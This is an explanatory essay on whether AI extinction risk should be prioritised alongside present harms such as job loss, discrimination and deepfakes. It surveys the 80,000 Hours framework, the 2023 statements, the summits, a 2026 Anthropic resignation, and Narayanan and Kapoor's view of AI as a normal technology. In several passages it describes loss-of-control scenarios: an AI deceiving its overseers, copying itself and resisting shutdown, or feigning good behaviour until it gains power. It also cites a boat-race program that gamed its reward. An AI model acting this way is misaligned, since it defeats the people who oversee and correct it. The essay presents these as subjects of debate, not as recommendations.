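# Whether Extinction Risk from AI Deserves Priority alongside the Harms AI Does Now

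## What the dispute is about and how it arose

Researchers, companies, campaigners and governments disagree about which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) the world should address first. Some hold that AI could end humanity and that preventing this should be among the world's top priorities. Others answer that employers already use AI to cut jobs, that states already use it to watch people and to choose whom to kill, and that stopping these harms should come before preventing a disaster that may never happen. Specialists have argued about this since at least the mid-2010s. The dispute became front-page news in September 2026, when a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

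An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A world government that used AI to make its tyranny permanent would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. *Extinction risk* is narrower and covers only the case in which humanity dies out. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe would be dying out early.

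*Near-term harms* are the damage that today's AI systems, or those of the next few years, do to identifiable people and institutions. Software that rejects qualified job applicants because of their race does this kind of harm. So does a chatbot that puts a translator out of work, which is an example of *practical disruption*, the part of near-term harm that comes from changes to jobs, schools, media and public services. The term "near-term" is a little misleading, since some people who fear extinction expect it within ten years. Near-term harms differ from extinction in that they affect particular people rather than everyone.

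People usually imagine AI leading to catastrophe in one of two ways, and the news site Axios describes both in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. In *misuse*, people use AI to do harm, for instance to design a biological weapon or cripple a power grid, which once took rare expertise. In *loss of control*, AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop or correct them. Such a system might deceive its overseers, copy itself elsewhere and resist shutdown. In the worst version, AI improves AI faster than anyone can follow, until it reaches *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Misuse falls on both sides of the dispute, because it includes fraud with cloned voices, which does near-term harm, and terrorism with engineered viruses, which might be catastrophic.

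### What "priority" can mean

Much of the dispute depends on what people mean by "priority", a word they use in at least three senses. It can mean a share of public attention, such as headlines, speeches and parliamentary hearings. It can mean a share of money and talent, as when a foundation chooses between grants or a graduate chooses a career. It can also mean precedence in law, which covers both the danger legislators deal with first and the rule that prevails when two conflict.

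A person can set different priorities for research funding and for legislation. They might think that research on loss of control deserves far more money, because so few people do it, and also that parliament should begin with automated hiring, where legislators can see the damage and know roughly what to forbid. An argument for funding the research therefore doesn't show that parliament should deal with loss of control first.

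For money and talent there is a standard method of ranking. It comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, gives the exact version, which has three tests:

- **Scale:** how much better would the world be if people solved the problem?
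- **Tractability**, or "solvability": if the resources devoted directly to the problem doubled, what fraction of it would people solve?
- **Neglectedness:** how few resources go to the problem already?

With suitable units, the three multiply into a single quantity:

(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

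The middle terms cancel, leaving the value of the *next* dollar, which can rank problems quite differently from their size. Suppose one problem does ten times as much damage as another and receives $1 billion a year, while the smaller one receives $10 million, and that doubling the money would solve 1% of either. The extra billion would do ten times as much good as the extra ten million but cost a hundred times as much, so each new dollar would do ten times more good on the smaller problem.

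An extra dollar also does less good as a problem receives more funding, because people take the best opportunities first. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, gives the example of childhood vaccination. In the 2000s, wider coverage in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. Large funders have since taken up most of that work, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved. Childhood disease is still important, but the next donor can do less about it. Similarly, someone can think that extinction from AI is the world's gravest problem and still doubt that another million dollars of research would reduce the risk.

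The method has two weaknesses when applied to AI. Its results depend on how broadly a problem is defined, and 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to rank above broad ones: "malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of it. "Loss of control" is narrow and "near-term harms" is very broad, so comparing them directly is biased towards loss of control. The second weakness is in how the method measures scale. The published scoring table treats reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1% as equal to curing cancer. 80,000 Hours calls such comparisons extremely uncertain and very sensitive to value judgements, and its own judgement relies on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. A reader who rejects longtermism can use the same method and rank the problems differently.

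The method also gives little guidance on law. A legislature writes rules that bind everyone rather than dividing its next dollar between two dangers, and one statute can address both.

### From Bostrom's book to the open letters

The idea that machines might outgrow human control is old, but most of the present debate's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage (2015) reviewed the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously* and laid out its central argument, which combines two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not be kind. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would still want many of the same things as means to those goals, such as their own survival and more resources.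 A superintelligence with carelessly chosen goals would therefore tend to be disastrous. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of an AI that is told to keep people safe and happy, and does so by sealing them all in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book, and Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. Sceptics at the time mostly doubted that the book's scenario would happen. The economist Robin Hanson thought that innovation was too spread out for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine-learning researcher, suspected that growing complexity would stall AI's progress. He later changed his position, and in 2023 he signed both of the public warnings described below. Brundage found the case for research persuasive, but noted that AI already affected billions of people daily, and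 that governing it more democratically might matter whether or not superintelligence ever arrived.

By 2023 the objection had changed. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, build minds that might replace humanity, and let machines flood the media with propaganda. They cited works in support, including "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models.

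Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote that paper, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". On 31 March she and her co-authors published a joint reply through DAIR (2023), a research institute. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology and listed what they thought the letter left out: companies that exploit workers and take data without permission, synthetic media that reproduce oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected to talk of "powerful digital minds", saying it shifts blame from the companies that build AI to the products.

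Their charge that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" is overstated. The signatories did raise propaganda and jobs, and they asked for watermarks on synthetic media, which DAIR supported, and for liability when AI causes harm. But they did not mention the workers who filter disturbing output for a living or the artists whose work the companies used, so the reply was right about the letter's emphasis. The reply also moved the argument from whether catastrophe would come to whether talking about it was doing damage. The claim that it was is the *distraction argument*, which the journal *Nature* took up in an editorial that June.

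### What the 2023 statement asks for

On 30 May 2023, between the letter and the editorial, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which is now the text that people on both sides quote most. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". More than 350 people, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had signed it when Goudarzi (2023) reported on it.

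The AI extinction statement makes a weaker claim than its supporters and critics often suppose. The signatories asked for extinction risk to be *a* priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, not above them or anything else. They did not mention near-term harms, so someone who wanted more money for work on discrimination than for work on extinction could have signed in good conscience. They also did not give a probability or say what kind of priority they meant. The organisers went further in their *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), whose headline put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", but they also called it crucial to address the harms that people around the world already felt.

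One can answer that the statement's effect matters more than its literal content, and that a sentence about extinction signed by three chief executives will draw attention away from other subjects regardless of what it leaves open. That may be so, but it is a claim about how newspapers and politicians react, and it needs separate evidence.

### Governments take up the subject, and drop it

In November 2023 the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023). The declaration called fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias "critically important". It also warned that the most capable models posed substantial risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" and could cause "catastrophic" harm, but it did not use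 the word "extinction".

In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) argues that policymakers were embarrassed to endorse science fiction and afraid to dismiss it, so they settled on "AI safety", a phrase vague enough to please everybody.

The French hosts of the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, called it the AI Action Summit. The American vice president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not safety. Stanford HAI, a university institute, said his speech captured the tone of the event. Within days the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, complained that the Paris summit had "guillotined" the work begun at Bletchley.

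MacCarthy welcomed it, saying extinction had always been a distraction from "real and urgent" risks. But MacCarthy's list of those risks includes new kinds of cyberattack and amateurs making biological weapons. Both are forms of misuse that could lead to catastrophe, so the concern MacCarthy really wanted to drop was loss of control.

Near-term harms did not fill the gap either. RUSI reported in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that delegates heard existential risk dismissed as science fiction from the opening address onwards, and that discussion of current harms was also "notably muted". If talk of extinction had been crowding out present harms, its absence might have made room for them. Paris is a single case, though, and the €109 billion of investment its hosts had to announce may have drawn attention away from both.

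Campaigners responded later in 2025 with a statement, published by the Future of Life Institute, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement has about 134,000 signatures. It goes further than the one-sentence statement of May 2023 because the prohibition would give extinction risk precedence in law.

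### The resignation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced in a thread on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, in the International Business Times, reproduced much of the thread. Coxon accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He said people at Anthropic understood them well, but felt bound to build superintelligence first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. His most widely shared claim was that the builders of AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

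Staff still at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within a decade, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon and Hubinger both said that current models pose no threat of extinction. They fear later systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them.

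By 10 September the thread had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026). Little in it was new, and in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why this warning had spread so widely when so many like it had not. Hubinger's reply is probably a large part of the reason. The writer Cal Newport found such responses from current staff more shocking than the resignation. Others thought Hubinger's post was a blunder or an attempt to use fear as marketing, since Anthropic was, according to Axios, only weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. That suspicion of marketing fits Coxon poorly, because he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company vested.

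Forlini made a different complaint, that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do. Coxon did suggest one measure, a temporary ban on making models more capable. Senator Bernie Sanders was already proposing to ban superintelligence outright. Axios noted that the public had been turning against AI for some time over jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

### The positions and what divides them

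People who want extinction risk to be one of the world's top priorities have different reasons. Longtermists point to the vast number of people who might live in the future if humanity survives. Others think the deaths of all eight billion people alive now would be reason enough.

The opposing side's reasons vary just as much. Some would put near-term harms first because those harms are certain and fall on people with little power to refuse them. Others make the *human frailty argument*, which holds that AI is dangerous only through human error or malice, so the effort should go toward preventing those. Still others distrust the "killer AI" story, the philosophy behind it and the companies that repeat it.

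The two sides disagree partly about morals, above all about whether people who do not yet exist should count. The rest of the disagreement is largely factual. They dispute how likely a catastrophe is and whether anyone can now make it less likely. They also dispute whether concern about extinction takes attention, money or legislation away from present harms, or brings more of all three to AI in general. It is also disputed whether the same measures, such as outside testing of models or liability for their makers, would reduce both dangers, or whether governments would at some point have to choose between them.

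## The case for putting present harms and disruption first

People who would put near-term harms first usually start with the victims. A student whose classmates shared a fake sexual image of her can describe the damage, and investigators can often find out which program made the image and which company sold it. Regulators who know the cause of a harm can try a remedy and see whether it works. For example, they can make employers audit their hiring software and check a year later whom it rejects. Nobody can test a measure against extinction this way, because if humanity survives the decade, no one will know whether the measure contributed.

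Delay also harms particular people now. An applicant whom a faulty program rejects this year won't get that job even if parliament acts in 2030.

Holders of this view add that forecasts of extinction give a government very little to act on. A minister who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade still doesn't know which systems to restrict, or how far a given restriction would lower that chance. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* (The Indian Express, 2026) objects to the estimate itself, because no empirical method exists for calculating the chance that an intelligence nobody has built will wipe people out.

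An ITWeb columnist would rather ask who approves an AI system, who checks its output and who answers for it when it fails (*We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, 2026). The columnist compares the fear of superintelligence with the Y2K scare, when people expected computers to break down in 2000 because of how they stored dates. Y2K turned out to be a repairable engineering fault, but programmers did most of the repairs before the harm arrived, which makes the comparison awkward for the columnist's case.

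### What anyone has counted

Job loss is the harm people mention most, and it is also the hardest to measure. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers laid off or dismissed in a typical month of 2024. HRD America reported that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month.

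Unlike the unemployment rate, which is a measurement, the Goldman figure is a tally of the reasons employers gave for cutting jobs. The true number could be lower, because a chief executive may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales if automation sounds better to investors. It could also be higher, because the tally misses firms that quietly stop hiring juniors. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, but those jobs are little help to a laid-off copywriter without construction skills.

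Researchers have measured chatbot use much better than chatbot harm. In November 2026, 404 Media reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend also reported more loneliness. The survey doesn't show whether chatbots made them lonelier or whether they turned to chatbots because they were already lonely.

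OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so this came to some 1.2 million people a week. Nobody knows how many of these people ChatGPT helped or hurt. Claims that a chatbot caused a death come mostly from lawsuits, such as the one Adam Raine's parents brought against OpenAI in August 2025 after he died at 16. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

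Discrimination is easier to test, because a researcher can change the name on an application and keep everything else the same. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington did so in 2024 with more than 500 publicly available résumés. The language models they used to rank the résumés favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests. They did not study what employers did with the rankings. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let applicants aged 40 and over bring a collective claim that Workday's screening software discriminates by age. Workday denies the claim, and the judge's order did not decide whether it is true.

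The best evidence for the present-harms case is a 2019 study of software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues identified who was harmed and why, and they tested a remedy. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The team traced this to the developers' decision to train the software to predict what a patient would cost, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the team and the manufacturer changed what the software predicted, they cut the bias by 84%.

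Sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people, are the harm most clearly caused by AI, because they wouldn't exist without the software. UNICEF estimated in February 2026, from surveys in 11 countries, that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. A month earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's X, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and didn't look at users' requests, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from invented figures. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 sets a specific requirement for platforms, which must remove such images of real people within 48 hours of a victim's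 request.

The claim that present harms have known causes holds well for deepfakes and some discrimination. It is much weaker for jobs and chatbots, where the numbers are large but AI's role is mostly attributed rather than established.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have developed the fullest theory behind this side of the dispute. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, proposes treating AI like electricity or the internet. They expect AI to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, over decades and with people in control throughout.

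Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four parts of "AI progress" that people tend to treat as one. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns a method into a usable product. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use the product, and *diffusion* is the wider process by which adoption spreads, often after firms, habits and laws have changed to suit it. A laboratory can greatly speed up invention without speeding up the later stages much, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nearly all the benefits and dangers come from those later stages.

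Electricity is their main example. For almost 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power did little for measured productivity. Factory owners had replaced their steam engines with electric motors, which gained them little. Productivity rose when they realised that electricity could be delivered wherever the work was, and rebuilt their factories around the production line. They then had to change how they trained, hired and organised workers.

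The same essay gives several reasons to expect AI to spread slowly. One is safety. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so in testing it was partly relying on doctors' own suspicions. Hospitals that have had this experience are slow to trust the next tool. Another reason is that mistakes in the real world can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed two decades because letting them learn by crashing was too dangerous. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so a model can't read it.

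Early figures on use fit this picture. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. They say that people who call AI's spread unprecedented confuse deployment, which can reach hundreds of millions of people overnight, with diffusion, which depends on what those people do with it.

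Slow diffusion affects how much priority extinction risk deserves because it would give institutions time to notice a dangerous system. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run something important. The obvious objection is that a system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some models already deceive people, but regard this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and keep further safeguards outside the system. This works only if detection keeps up with deception, and they give reasons to hope it will but do not demonstrate it.

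"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI acts against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show whether the danger exists at all. The essay compares it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until more observation settled whether it would. A 10% chance of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because watching for longer won't reveal that the risk was zero all along. Nor is more research needed to show that discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power are real risks. The essay argues that, if AI is a normal technology, these matter far more than the catastrophic risks. It does not cover military AI.

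### Resilience before restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy of resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can have powerful AI, for instance through licences, export controls or a ban on publishing models for anyone to download.

Phishing shows how training a model to refuse harmful requests differs from defending against misuse. A criminal uses a model to write an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. The model can't distinguish this email from ordinary marketing, because the harm depends on what the criminal does with it afterwards. Training the model to refuse would therefore block honest users or miss the criminals. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training work regardless of who or what wrote the email. Supporters of this view apply the same reasoning to biological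 weapons. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps against terrorists whether or not they use AI.

Their objections to nonproliferation are mostly practical. The knowledge needed to build strong models is already widespread and training is getting cheaper, so a government would have to keep tightening its controls to keep them effective. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which the same institute published in May 2026, estimates that models open to everyone trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restriction would delay access only briefly. Restriction also leaves a few companies in control of the technology, and if everyone relies on the same few models, one flaw exposes everyone. They cite the American government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. Court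 rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit in the same essay that governments have been bad at building resilience. Building it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. They want governments to get better at this slow work, but concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

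None of this is an argument against laws on present harms. A legal scholar who reviewed their work for Jotwell, where academics recommend new scholarship, notes that their argument "does not extend" to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or the displacement of workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in October 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. They proposed that the extinction warnings are sincere, wrong, and bad for AI safety, whereas most commentators had assumed the warnings were either true or a marketing trick. But they shared the concern of those giving the warnings that societies spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, and gave pandemics as an example. In 2019 an international panel warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person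 per year. Governments didn't spend the money, and Covid-19 arrived within months.

### What Brookings and AlgorithmWatch advise

Some people who put present harms first still think the fear of extinction is reasonable. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, accepts most of the reasoning behind it. Developers often fail to specify what they want. In one well-known case, they rewarded a program for points in a boat race, and it circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing. The same kind of mistake could be disastrous in a superintelligence, as Bostrom had argued. The commentary nevertheless advises policymakers and researchers to give "the bulk of their time and energy" to more urgent risks, while making sure they understand the existential one. Resources are limited, and it expects work on the misbehaviour of today's models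 to yield clues for controlling later ones.

That advice depended on a forecast that AI able to threaten humanity was still far off. Brookings cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce general intelligence. It also said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even as well as an ordinary human technician. That claim was out of date by the summer of 2026, as Narayanan and Kapoor's own experiments show. People can still follow the advice, since money is no less scarce, but the claim that there is "plenty of time" needs a new defence.

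Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how other people reason about them. In their view, people who talk about superintelligence treat its arrival as settled, when societies could still choose to avoid it. They argue that multiplying a guessed probability by the value of countless future lives gives an exact-looking answer that will outweigh any concern about the present, however weak the guess. Such calculations also cannot account for dignity or rights, which many moral views forbid trading away for a benefit elsewhere.

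They add that human rights violations can themselves lead to catastrophe, because abuses may weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy may be unable to cooperate against a serious threat. They find this route to catastrophe about as plausible as misaligned AI and think it gets much less attention, partly because it is harder to model. Their programme consists of assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights, investigating data centres and the workers who train AI, and testing chatbots, as they did during German regional elections, when the safeguards failed to recognise regional candidates.

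The objection to multiplying by future lives applies to longtermists, but not to people like Hubinger, who fear for those alive in the next ten years and don't need to count distant generations for the expected harm to be large. The criticism that people treat superintelligence as inevitable fits some company executives, but hardly fits the campaigners who asked for its prohibition in 2025, since they wouldn't seek to ban something they thought nobody could prevent.

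### Certainty does not settle rank

The main reply to the case for present harms is that a harm can be certain and still deserve lower priority than an uncertain one. This reply relies on *expected value*, the sum of the possible outcomes with each multiplied by its probability. A measure with a 1% chance of sparing a million people an injury has a higher expected value than one that will definitely spare 1,000 people the same injury, because 1% of a million is 10,000. For this reason, 80,000 Hours ranks problems by factors that include their size and how much of them extra effort would solve, but not whether the damage has begun.

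Present harms may well be easier to prevent. Obermeyer's team could quantify the effect of its remedy, and no one can do that for a measure against loss of control. But this is a reason to prefer particular remedies, not to prioritise near-term harms as a class. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that researchers still can't agree how much damage social media feeds have done, because the harm is hard to trace to the product. Companion chatbots look more like social media in this respect than like faulty hospital software.

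The example of pandemics makes it even harder to rest the case on certainty. In 2019 the next pandemic had no identifiable victims either, and Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should have paid to prepare for it. They would answer that pandemics have happened before, so experts can estimate their frequency, while nobody has a record of past superintelligences or a precise model of one. That justifies distrusting a figure like 10%, but not replacing it with a low one. The Indian Express columnist dismisses the number but still argues that "rejecting the prediction does not require rejecting the precaution", and asks for systems that people can test and switch off.

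The asteroid also suggests that a speculative risk can be urgent. Astronomers knew that YR4's true chance of impact might be zero, but they kept observing it until they were sure. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with this approach. They make reducing uncertainty a main aim of policy and support more money for research on AI's risks, with a larger share for questions such as how criminals actually use AI. They resist restricting people's freedom based on a guess, so they disagree with those who fear extinction much more over law than over research.

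### Fast progress and slow change

Events in 2026 have cast further doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of gradual change. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194* that many forecasters then brought their predictions forward, with some expecting AI that improves itself as early as 2027. Mowshowitz thought some of them had moved too far, and told readers to prepare also for a 2029 in which things look "mostly normal". Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech in *Import AI 477* that told economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok to expect rapid change. A critic writing in *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suspects that Narayanan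 and Kapoor's essay is popular because people would like it to be true, but even if that is so, it is not evidence about how fast AI will spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their theory never depended on slow invention. They wrote in 2025 that impacts will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a new breakthrough wouldn't count against them. Most AI news therefore doesn't test the theory, but evidence about what people do with AI does, and some of it supports them. Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 show only a quarter of US businesses using AI.

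Their strongest example is software engineering, where AI is furthest along. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told Mounk that AI already writes most of the code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. Narayanan divides such work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes checking the result and taking responsibility for it. AI has reduced the time spent on building, and the other two parts have expanded to fill it. Mounk asked what would stop AI from taking over those parts as well in three, five or ten years, perhaps in new companies designed around it. We can't tell from a 2026 employment figure whether that will happen.

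In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The forecasting site Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026 and found a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points per question. A tie is consistent with the prediction, but a clear win for the AI systems would refute it.

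Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, would hurt the theory most. Narayanan and Kapoor tested how near it is in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They had AI agents work on the central questions of two high-quality unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. In their account of the experiment, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor warn that most other tests use narrow tasks with checkable answers, which are the easiest for AI. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the engineering alone is far more than Brookings thought agents could do a year earlier.

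They think that even if AI learned to improve itself, it would still have to overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as regulation, unwritten knowledge and the cost of experiments. They are less sure of this than of their other claims. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan repeated the condition in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, where he said the framework holds "unless and until" something like that breaks the link between past and future.

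Slow adoption also protects people from some dangers much better than from others. It gives a law firm or a hospital years to adjust. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker needn't wait for any organisation to change its habits. Against misuse they rely on resilience, which they say governments have barely begun to build. An AI company that uses its newest model for its own research also has little need to wait for other organisations to change. The systems that Coxon and Hubinger fear would appear inside such companies first, before slow adoption had done much to restrain them.

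## The argument that people, not machines, are the main danger

Jacob Coxon's resignation also revived an older reply to warnings of extinction, that people are more dangerous than anything they build. The technology journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, expects any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value it. Franzen fears "my fellow humans using AI to kill and harm one another". The expectation about intelligent machines contradicts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The fear of other people doesn't depend on that expectation, and many who share the fear make no prediction about superintelligence.

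People who argue this way usually conflate three claims. The historical claim is that people have done practically all the deliberate mass killing so far, so AI need not be the main threat. The causal claim is that whatever AI does traces back to human choices. The practical claim is that reforming people and institutions will reduce the risk from AI. Only the practical claim bears directly on where effort should go, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Someone can believe that people started every war and that engineers are to blame for every AI accident, and still fear that a future accident will kill everyone.

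### The record so far

War and massacre killed around 244,600 people in 2025, according to *UCDP* (2026), Uppsala University's summary of figures from its Conflict Data Program. OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) puts the 2024 total at 187,000. Researchers at Uppsala counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state, more than in any year since 1946. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for at least 94,700 of the deaths.

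Another 76,500 people died in one-sided violence, the researchers' term for the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or an armed group. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) puts the previous year's figure at 14,200. Most of the rise came from massacres in Sudan, after paramilitaries captured the city of El Fasher. The Uppsala researchers count only direct killings, so their figures leave out people who die of hunger or disease because of a war. Nobody keeps a comparable count for AI. Such a count would partly overlap with the Uppsala one, because it would include people killed in wars by armies that pick targets with AI.

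People have also been able to do far worse for decades. The world had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Between 2,100 and 2,200 of them were on ballistic missiles at high alert. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range warheads, expired that February. When nuclear-armed India and Pakistan fought briefly in May 2025, India attacked Pakistani bases that probably have nuclear roles.

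The historical claim is therefore true, but it tells us little about new dangers. At the start of August 1945, nuclear weapons had killed nobody, so ranking threats by past deaths would have put them below rifles. Past deaths are good evidence about dangers that change little from year to year, such as artillery, but poor evidence about superintelligence, a kind of agent that has never existed. The lack of a record also doesn't show that a superintelligence would be deadly.

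One could even take the record as a warning. People became the main danger to one another, and to most other large animals, because they plan, cooperate and make weapons better than any rival. If machines came to do these things better than people, the record would be little comfort. The analogy is loose, though, because people evolved while competing for food, mates and territory, and machines did not.

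Nor does one danger become smaller because another is large. The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known comparison in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years from several causes:

| Cause | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with human interests | about 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
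| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |

If a 1 in 10 risk from AI and a 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − (9/10 × 29/30), or 13%. A reader who became more worried about engineered viruses would then have no reason to worry less about AI.

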